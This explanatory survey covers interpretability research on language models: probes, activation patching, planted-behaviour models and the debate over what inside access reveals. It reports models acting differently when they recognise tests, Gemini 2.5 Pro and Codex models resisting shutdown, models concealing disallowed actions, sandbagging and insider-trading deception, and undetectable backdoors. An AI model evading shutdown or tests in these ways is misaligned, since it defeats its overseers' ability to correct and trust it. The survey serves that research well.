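# Interpreting Language Models Through Their Activations and Weights: What Inside Access Makes Possible and Where It Fails

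## What access to a model's weights and activations provides

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, that takes in text and scores every possible next piece of text. Developers choose its architecture and training data, but they do not write the rules it follows. The model's weights, which number in the billions or even trillions, start as random numbers. Each time the model tries to predict the next word of a training text, the training process adjusts the weights so that the correct word becomes slightly more likely. After trillions of such steps, the weights are fixed, but training does not produce a description of what they do.

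Anyone with a model's weights can run the model and record every intermediate number it computes. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a complete map of a brain and an electrode on each neuron, but adds that these numbers are not an explanation. Interpretability research tries to provide one. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies the internal computations that produce a model's behaviour.

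### One prompt through a transformer

Most language models are transformers. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

From then on the model keeps one running vector at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because every layer reads from it and adds its own result back. A layer makes two additions to the current vector h:

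h_mid = h + attention(h)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, each layer computes h_next = h + attention + MLP. Attention moves information between positions. At the start, the vector at "is" encodes little more than the word "is", and attention can copy information about "France" into it from the word before. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) associates MLPs with transforming information and retrieving stored facts.

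After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a model that has learned the answer assigns "Paris" a high probability. The model then appends a token and repeats the process.

Since each layer only adds to the vector, the final vector equals the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP blocks added. An investigator can therefore calculate how much any block contributed directly to the score for "Paris". A block's indirect contribution is harder to measure, because what it adds also changes what later blocks compute.

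Weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, while activations, including the residual-stream vectors, are the numbers the model computes for a particular prompt. Gradients measure how much a chosen output, such as the score for "Paris", would rise or fall if a given weight or activation changed very slightly. Training uses gradients to determine whether to increase or decrease each weight. Investigators use them to quickly estimate which internal parts matter, but these estimates are based on tiny changes and can be wrong about the effects of large ones.

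### Levels of access

Most people who use a language model never see its weights or activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the usual names for levels of access from software testing and adds two of its own, including "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the investigator gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test questions, manual search for harmful outputs |
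| Grey-box (partial) | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Searches for failures that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and the ability to retrain | Analysis of internal mechanisms, gradient-guided attacks, fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Tracing a problem to the data or to a design decision |

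Access to data and documentation is separate from access to the model. A person can download a model's weights and know almost nothing about its training data, and a regulator might receive extensive documentation without the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates the two for this reason, and treats the time allowed for an evaluation as a further dimension. A developer can also provide an intermediate form of access by letting outsiders run any analysis through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access.

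The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box do not have uniform definitions. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has server logs, system prompts and records of the model's tool use, but no access to its internals, and white-box access includes the training data. Readers therefore learn little from the label "grey-box" unless an audit report lists what the auditors could access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations. Some black-box evaluators also receive the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. That text is still an output, and it may not match the computation behind the answer. Whether audits need more access than this is disputed.

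### Reading, changing and comparing

White-box access lets an investigator do three things that a user cannot.

One use of this access is to read activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain layer carries information about parts of speech. The researcher collects sentences with each word labelled as a noun, a verb and so on, runs them through the model, and records that layer's residual-stream vector at each word. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the information is present in the activations, though the model may not use it.

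Access also lets investigators change something inside the model and watch the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one method, activation patching, with the prompts "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". The investigator records an activation on the Italian prompt and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the French one. If the answer shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two answers. The experiment cannot locate information the prompts share, such as that the answer should be a city. Investigators can also neutralise a component (ablation) or add a vector to the activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction (steering). These edits last for a single run, whereas an edit to the weights stays in place and can affect every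 later prompt.

The remaining use is comparing two versions of a model, usually before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple method. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, took the activations at a middle layer for the first five tokens, and averaged the difference. They translated this average into words with a standard decoding method. For a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", although the researchers had not chosen the text for any connection with finance.

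### Concepts as directions

All these methods have to find meaning in vectors with thousands of entries, and single entries seldom mean much on their own. Individual neurons often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated, and nothing in the architecture favors one coordinate of the residual stream over another. Researchers have therefore turned to directions in activation space, which combine many entries.

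The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction φ. If so, the projection of an activation h onto φ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h should push the model's behaviour towards the concept. For example, if φ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), the projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Adding 2φ to h gives (4.2, 2.6), which raises the projection by 2, to 4.6. A probe estimates such a direction in order to read the concept from activations, and a steering vector is a direction that an investigator adds to them. Researchers call a property that a model represents in this way a feature. A model may represent more features than its vectors have entries by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition.

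The evidence supports a weak form of the hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite the success of simple probes across many models and concepts, and experiments in which intervening on a single direction changes behaviour as intended. They also list counterexamples, such as features that interact nonlinearly or spread over several subspaces. Even a direction that works may capture only part of how a model represents a concept. Other researchers have found a direction that steers models towards or away from refusing a request, but this does not show that models represent refusal only along that direction.

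### What an explanation has to do

An explanation of why a model produced a particular output must identify what the output depended on, predict what the model will do on new inputs and when someone intervenes on that cause, and do all this better than rival explanations of the same output. A probe that works or a patch that changes the output is a finding about the model, but doesn't by itself meet this standard. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. They also criticise researchers in the field for often treating hypotheses as conclusions.

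In a hypothetical lender's past files, all the applicants with heavy debts live in the north of the city and all those with light debts live in the south. The lender's model rejects the northern applicants and approves the southern ones. One analyst concludes that the model bases its decisions on debt, another that it uses district, and these familiar cases are not enough to show who is right.

| Application | Debt account predicts | District account predicts | Model's decision |
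|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy debt, north (past files) | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Light debt, south (past files) | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Light debt, north (new test) | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| Heavy debt, south (new test) | Reject | Approve | Approve |

A loan officer would probably point to debt, and that explanation fits every past file. Only the two new applications show that debt is not the cause. They are evidence for district over debt, but if a branch code on the form always matches the district, the code could be the real cause, and the analyst would need another test to separate the two.

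Something similar happens with real models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on pairs of loan applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair with identical finances, the model approved one application and rejected the other, and its written reasoning cited religion in neither case. It called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but said in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 inputs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The effect is small, so finances may well settle most applications, but an explanation that mentions only debt omits the factor that changed the flipped decisions.

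The same kind of test sometimes supports an explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, investigated why Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of numbers a short program function returns. They suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" misled it. The model made the error in 26 of 30 responses with those names, but in only 1 of 30 with the names "a" and "b".

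Neither study needed inside access, because both asked which part of the input mattered. How the model gets from the input to the answer is a further question, and behaviour alone may not settle it, since two models can give identical answers through different computations. Explanations of the internal route need their own tests. Barez and colleagues propose scores for two of them, in which "removing" a component means replacing its activations with neutral reference values:

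necessity = 1 − (performance with the component removed ÷ normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with everything else removed ÷ normal performance

Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly. With one group of components removed it answers 18% correctly, and with only that group active it answers 63%. Necessity is then 0.8, the share of the original accuracy lost, and sufficiency is 0.7, the share kept. These figures mean little until the investigator has repeated both tests on randomly chosen groups of the same size and checked that removing the group does not damage unrelated abilities just as badly. Under the framework, the investigator also checks whether the finding holds with a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt, and whether people given the explanation predict the model's behaviour on unseen inputs better than people without it.

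### Models with known answers

As Karvonen and colleagues note, the true causes of an ordinary model's behaviour are usually unknown, so researchers cannot check an explanation against them directly. Researchers therefore build models with a known hidden behaviour, here called planted-behaviour models and usually called "model organisms" in the literature. They train the behaviour into a model, then give the model to an investigator who does not know what the behaviour is. If investigators with a certain tool find the behaviour more often than those without it, researchers credit the tool.

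Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in models that answer medical questions. One model favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman. To check that this had worked, they used two sets of questions that differed only in whether the triggering detail appeared. The model should give the biased answer often when the detail is present and rarely when it is absent. If it gives that answer often in both cases, it may have learned to diagnose arthritis in everyone. They also require that the model keep its general abilities and that its writing and activations look natural when the planted behaviour is not triggered. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of such models for testing auditing tools, adds that the model should not disclose the behaviour when asked, because auditors could then find it with a direct question.

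These requirements are hard to meet, and failing to meet them can distort a tool's scores in either direction. The traces that fine-tuning left in the Qwen model may be a kind of overfitting to a narrow dataset, and mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed them. A tool that depends on such traces would score better in the test than on a model that acquired its flaw naturally. Damage to a model's general abilities can also lower a tool's score. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 published models with a gentler method, and one simple reading technique tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models that had acquired the same behaviour through different training methods and found a substantial gap between the easiest and the hardest to interpret in most cases.

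When researchers deliberately train a behaviour into a model, they know what the behaviour is and what triggers it, but not how the network carries it out. To test explanations of the mechanism, they can instead set a network's weights by hand, or compile a simple program into them, so that they know every step of the computation. These networks are far smaller and simpler than the models people want to explain.

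## Three views of what inside access can deliver

Researchers who study the insides of the same models with similar tools expect different things from the work. Some expect to eventually recover the whole computation a network performs. Others want tools that catch or fix particular problems, and will leave most of the network unexplained if the tools work. Sceptics doubt that looking inside a large network will often produce reliable explanations. Some people hold two of these positions. For example, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argues that internal signals are useful but that researchers will never be able to use them to certify a model as safe.

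### Networks can be reverse-engineered

In 2020 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, set out a research programme in *Zoom In* with Nick Cammarata and colleagues. They compared their situation to biology after the microscope, when people could see cells and had to work out what the cells did. They studied InceptionV1, an image-classification network, and made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of a network, weights connect features into circuits that carry out small, recognisable computations, and different networks tend to learn similar features and circuits.

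One of their circuits detects cars. Its final neuron takes input from neurons in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels, and the weights between them depend on position. A window excites the car neuron if it appears in the upper part of the neuron's field of view and inhibits it in the lower part. Wheels do the reverse. Together, the weights amount to a rule that cars have windows above wheels. The network learned this rule in training, and anyone can test it by checking whether an upside-down car excites the neuron less.

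People who hold this view point to how much an investigator can see and control in a model. Someone with the weights can repeat a run exactly and change one number while holding the rest fixed, which a neuroscientist can never do with a brain. They argue that if a model deceives its users, something in its weights makes it do so, and that failing to find it counts against current methods more than against the goal. Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to language models in 2021 and compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped the result might even help researchers anticipate safety problems in models that did not exist yet.

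That hope rests on an argument about situations nobody has tested. Suppose a model behaves well unless its prompt contains one particular sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ such sequences, so testers will not find the right one by chance, even though the weights that respond to it are already in the model. Good behaviour on a million prompts is a reason to trust the model on similar prompts, but according to this argument, people need to know the mechanism behind that behaviour to trust the model on very different ones.

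A very small network shows what this knowledge can look like. Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers a and b modulo 113, so that totals wrap round to zero at 113 as hours do at 12. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got the rest right too. The network had learned to turn each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies w, each a multiple of 2π/113. It combined them through identities such as

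cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and scored each candidate answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the frequencies. For a = 100 and b = 20, the candidate 7 makes a + b − c equal to 113, so every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 and 7 wins. The same reasoning covers the pairs that were missing from the training data. A network that had memorised a table of sums would give no reason to expect correct answers there.

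In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), credits Olah with one of the first truly systematic attempts to open the black box and understand all its pieces. The essay describes the problems that result from not understanding models, including people's inability to judge whether AI systems are sentient. Amodei imagines something like a brain scan for models, and sets Anthropic the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This goal is much less demanding than recovering source code. A scan could detect most problems while leaving much of the network unexplained, so the essay aims for more understanding than its stated goal requires.

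Some researchers still defend the fuller ambition. Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, days after DeepMind's team announced that it had abandoned that ambition. Gao compares outside testing to debugging with print statements, where each experiment yields a little information and the accumulated picture can mislead. A proper debugger shows the programmer several wrong assumptions at once. In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire went further. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model's own neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence that networks are tangled. Cammarata also expects AI agents to run the experiments at scale. If they can, the amount of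 labour required becomes a weaker objection than it was when people did all the work by hand.

The best reply is that a mechanism can be present in the weights and still be impossible to find in practice. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can hide a trigger in certain simple kinds of network so that no efficient procedure will find it, even with full access to the weights. Ordinary training involves no such adversary, but the resulting networks can still be hard to interpret. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers had yet to interpret. Results on open models also may not apply to the most capable models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of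 Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters welcomes Goodfire's work but notes that outsiders cannot tell whether it applies to laboratories' models with unpublished architectures.

The argument about untested situations also holds only if researchers can explain nearly all of the network. If they can explain 95% of it, the five-token trigger may be in the other 5%.

### Internal signals are useful without a full explanation

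Google DeepMind's team once shared the goal of complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda wrote with seven colleagues in December 2025, explains why the team gave it up. The post still treats reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work, and doesn't call for everyone to stop. But it argues that the next researcher to enter the field would probably do more good working on something else.

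Disappointment was part of the reason. When an investigator removes a component from a network, other components often take over some of its work, so the experiment understates what the component did. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which approximate activations as sums of a few entries from a learned dictionary, leave an error that shows no sign of going away. Most techniques explain one pass through the network, but capable models reason over long stretches of sampled text and call outside tools. The team came to think that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Researchers have made little progress in understanding those rules.

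The team had also lost faith in how it measured progress. For much of 2024 it worked on SAEs and scored them by how accurately they rebuilt activations from few dictionary entries. The scores improved, but nobody could say how useful an SAE with a given score would be. The team learned more by testing SAEs on tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the post appeared, Nanda says that SAEs were good at suggesting explanations researchers had not thought of, but that probes and steering vectors did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

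This led to the post's central recommendation, which is to work on proxy tasks. A researcher starts with a goal that no one can test yet, such as stopping future models from acting differently when they recognise a test. The researcher then chooses an objective task on a current model where success would be evidence of progress towards that goal. One such task is to find a hidden goal that colleagues have planted in a model. Another is to predict which small change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The post warns against optimising too hard for the proxy, because a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could top a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but if they find no signs that an idea works within about two weeks, the team reconsiders it.

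In the post's leading example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and recorded the difference between the activations they produced. When the team subtracted this difference from the model's activations during the alignment tests, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. The team had little idea how Sonnet represented tests in general, and needed none of the complex tools that the field had spent years building.

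According to the post, researchers should start with simple methods whenever these might plausibly work. They should spend a few days trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and develop something new only if those fail. DeepMind's team took this approach with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through a set of maths problems, occasionally even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. White-box methods required a lot of resources on so large a model, so the researchers first read its written reasoning. The reasoning suggested that Gemini was confused because it could not both finish the problems and comply. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini complied every time, so they did not need to examine its activations. Palisade Research found that some of OpenAI's Codex models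 still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

People who take this view don't expect interpretability to provide guarantees. In a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, Google DeepMind's team describes interpretability as excellent at qualitative insight but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore does not try to prove that a model is aligned, which would require showing that it has no harmful tendencies, and prefers to investigate single incidents. For example, if a model inserts a security flaw into monitoring software, investigators don't need to understand the rest of the network to collect evidence about whether it did so deliberately.

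A year later Anthropic's team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, recalls that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now puts more weight on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's first reasons concern urgency, whereas DeepMind's team had also stressed slow progress. Models have grown better at solving problems without writing out the steps, which makes their outputs a weaker basis for monitoring and raises the value of tools that read activations. Models have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to conceal disallowed actions, and researchers need to find out why. Lindsey also expects interpretability to help anticipate how training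 will shape a model's alignment. Anthropic still describes the team's purpose as explaining models' behaviour to find problems that are hard to see from outside.

Critics of the pragmatic turn worry that it will miss discoveries. One commenter on DeepMind's post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. The team grants that undirected research may lead to the largest breakthroughs, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it. Its members disagree about how much to prioritise such work.

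A more direct objection to the Sonnet experiment is that the vector that suppressed the model's awareness of tests might also have carried some concept related to misbehaviour. In that case, the intervention created part of the 8% it seemed to reveal. DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but calls it an important possibility to check, which would require finding out what the vector does inside the model. Unless researchers know why such a tool works, they also can't be confident that it will keep working on the future models they intend it for.

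### Inside access rarely yields trustworthy explanations

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested their field's methods on a system that people already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles. They had its complete wiring and could record all 3,510 transistors at every moment, far more than anyone has for a brain. As examples of behaviour, they had the chip run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

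Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study patients with brain lesions. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 made no difference. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. Those transistors form general-purpose parts, such as adders, that one game happened to need and another did not, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen, but this told them little about what those transistors did. Other standard analyses detected real signals, including the chip's clock, but didn't show how the processor handled information. Removing transistors corresponds to ablation in a language model, and looking for activity that tracks some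 property is close to probing. On the chip, both methods produced true findings that were misleading about how it worked.

The chip can still be understood. Engineers designed it, and enthusiasts had reconstructed its circuit from photographs, which is how Jonas and Kording obtained their simulation. Their study is therefore evidence against the methods they applied, and a reason to test methods on systems people already understand. It does not show that large networks cannot be explained. But the chip's intelligibility is only weak evidence that language models can be understood, because the 6502's designers built it in orderly layers and nobody did the same for a language model.

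In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue more broadly that complex systems such as brains, organisations, the weather and AI models do not reduce to a few simple mechanisms. The size of large models illustrates the difficulty. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, while a thousand-page book holds about two megabytes of text, so a book-length account would have to be a million times shorter than the model. Some models could be compressed a great deal without losing much, but many rare behaviours may depend on details that no short account could include. Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the field's record, from pictures of what single neurons respond to through to sparse autoencoders, and find repeated excitement followed by disappointing results.

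Their alternative still uses inside access. Meteorologists forecast from fronts and pressure systems without tracking molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to work from the top down in the same way. For example, a researcher would look for the large-scale pattern of activations that goes with honesty, and read or adjust it. This is close to the pragmatic view. The reply to the rest of their argument is that few questions about a model require a summary of the whole model. To explain why a model refused a particular request, an investigator needs to find the factors that mattered to that refusal, and there may be few of them even in a very large network.

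Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to explaining opaque models at all when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, since an explanation that matched it completely would be the model. If the explanation agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a person seeking a loan or bail cannot know which group they are in. Rudin also shows that an explanation can look reasonable but be uninformative. Some methods highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, and for one photograph of a husky, the highlighted areas looked much the same whether the method was explaining the label "husky" or "flute".

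Rudin argues that developers should build models that people can read from the start. One example is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that may use more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin concludes that when the data is structured and the variables are meaningful, there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

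Language models are a much harder case because their input is raw text, and no one has written a readable list of rules that lets a computer hold a conversation or write software. Google DeepMind's team sees some progress on networks that are interpretable by design, but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable models. For now, Rudin's advice applies mostly to where people should use language models. A bank that needs a reliable reason for every rejection can use a scoring rule to make the decision and a language model to draft the letter.

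Nanda's scepticism is different because it comes from someone who works on these methods every day. Nanda argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025) that no current approach is on course to show with high confidence that a powerful model is free of deception. The tools miss features and leave errors, so an investigator who finds no sign of deception cannot tell whether there was none or the tool missed it. In *Neel Nanda on the Race to Read AI Minds*, an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda said that the idea of full understanding "hasn't really panned out" and saw no realistic prospect of the robust guarantees some people want.

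Nanda still thinks internal methods are worth having as one layer of defence among several, because tests of behaviour are unreliable too. A capable model could behave well whenever it suspected a test. How much a layer adds depends on whether it misses the same models as the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of deceptive models and an internal monitor misses 20%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of deceptive models escape both. If every model that fools the monitor also fools the tests, 20% escape both, and an auditor who assumed independence will be badly overconfident. Researchers have to measure the overlap, because they can't work it out from the two error rates.

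### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about what particular experiments can establish. A probe may show that a model's activations contain some piece of information, but people differ over how often that means the model uses it. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity tracked pixel brightness even though they had no direct role in setting it. People also disagree about what edits show. Steering Sonnet 4.5 changed its behaviour, which may be enough for an auditor, but anyone trying to reverse-engineer the model will want to know whether the change came about through the mechanism the model normally uses.

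Reverse-engineering a network also requires dividing it into parts that can be analyzed. Goodfire's researchers believe that neurons can serve as those parts, DeepMind's team has become doubtful about learned dictionaries, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that any set of parts will be small and simple enough to help. Even with good parts, two different accounts of the same computation might fit the evidence equally well. Describing an internal state in words can introduce further errors, even when the description is fluent.

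Other disputes are about results. If the pragmatic case is right, auditors with inside access should find hidden problems more often than auditors who only read outputs, and researchers can measure whether they do. DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams both think internals can help establish why a model misbehaved in a particular case. Sceptics will ask whether such an explanation would have survived a serious attempt to refute it. The newest disagreement is over whether AI systems can do the reverse-engineering. If they can read a network's weights and explain them correctly, it may become practical for networks so large that people had given up on them. Otherwise, they may only produce plausible explanations faster than anyone can check them.

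## Does information found in activations show what the model uses?

Since probes became popular in the late 2010s, researchers have worried that models may not use the information probes find. The question matters more now that companies run probes on live traffic and safety researchers hope to use them to catch models that lie.

### How a probe works

To train a probe for lies, a researcher labels a model's lies 1 and its honest answers 0, and records the activation vector h for each answer at a chosen layer, usually averaged over the answer's tokens. Training then looks for a vector w and a number b that make

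p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

close to 1 for the lies and close to 0 for the honest answers. Here w·h multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. With w = (2, −1), b = −1 and h = (1.5, 0.5), the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. This method is called logistic regression. Only w and b change in training, and the language model stays the same.

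A simpler method needs no fitting. The researcher subtracts the average activation for honest answers from the average for lies:

w = mean(h for lies) − mean(h for honest answers)

An answer counts as a lie if w·h exceeds a cut-off. The direction w reflects every way the two groups differ on average, including accidental ones such as tone. Logistic regression can ignore an accidental difference, but will rely on one that helps separate the training examples.

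The researcher tests the probe on held-out examples from the same source, and then on examples from a different source. The usual score is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Probes usually score well on examples from the same source. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used ten collections of honest and deceptive answers, and probes trained and tested on the same collection scored at least 0.993 on nine of them. Scores on a different source are often far lower, and they matter more for catching lies that nobody has collected yet.

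### Why an accurate probe can mislead

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may have learned the task instead of revealing something the language model had computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a measure of this, called selectivity, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can only memorise which label goes with which word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

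| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same network could learn almost any labelling of words. The control also changed how ELMo's layers ranked. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words were easier to identify from it.

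The random-label control has a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probing method scored 74.48% on random labels, although it was the most selective method in the paper's other tests. The model's activations may already identify each word, so the probe is not necessarily the only source of the answer. Selectivity therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

Researchers still use control tasks, but they design them around the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among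 activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

Even a highly selective probe only shows that the information is available. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, depends on such information by removing it. They trained a linear probe for a property on BERT's activations, deleted the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label, and then had BERT predict words from the remaining activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

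| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

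A probe could tell where phrases began, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions. Removing grammatical relations between words cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy to 7.1%, but deleting as many random directions cut it to 12.3%, so most of the drop can't be attributed to the loss of grammatical information.

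The figures in the table come from edits to BERT's final layer, but an earlier layer may already have used the phrase boundaries. BERT could also see the words it had to predict, which is why its normal accuracy was so high. When the researchers hid those words, as in BERT's original training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for removing random directions. The method also misses information that a linear probe cannot find, and it may remove other properties correlated with the one under study.

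### Probes for lies

Researchers usually define a lie as a statement that a model makes but believes is false. A probe for lies is therefore supposed to detect something about the model's beliefs, which nobody can check directly.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported the best-known early success in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025). As Natarajan and colleagues describe the method, the researchers gave a model the same simple factual statements twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once to pretend to be a deceptive one. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe's training data included "The blue whale is the" but not the ending that made the statement true or false. The probe therefore had to learn from how the instruction changed the activations. They then tested it on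 answers the model wrote itself in more realistic situations, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test, and the AUROC was above 0.96.

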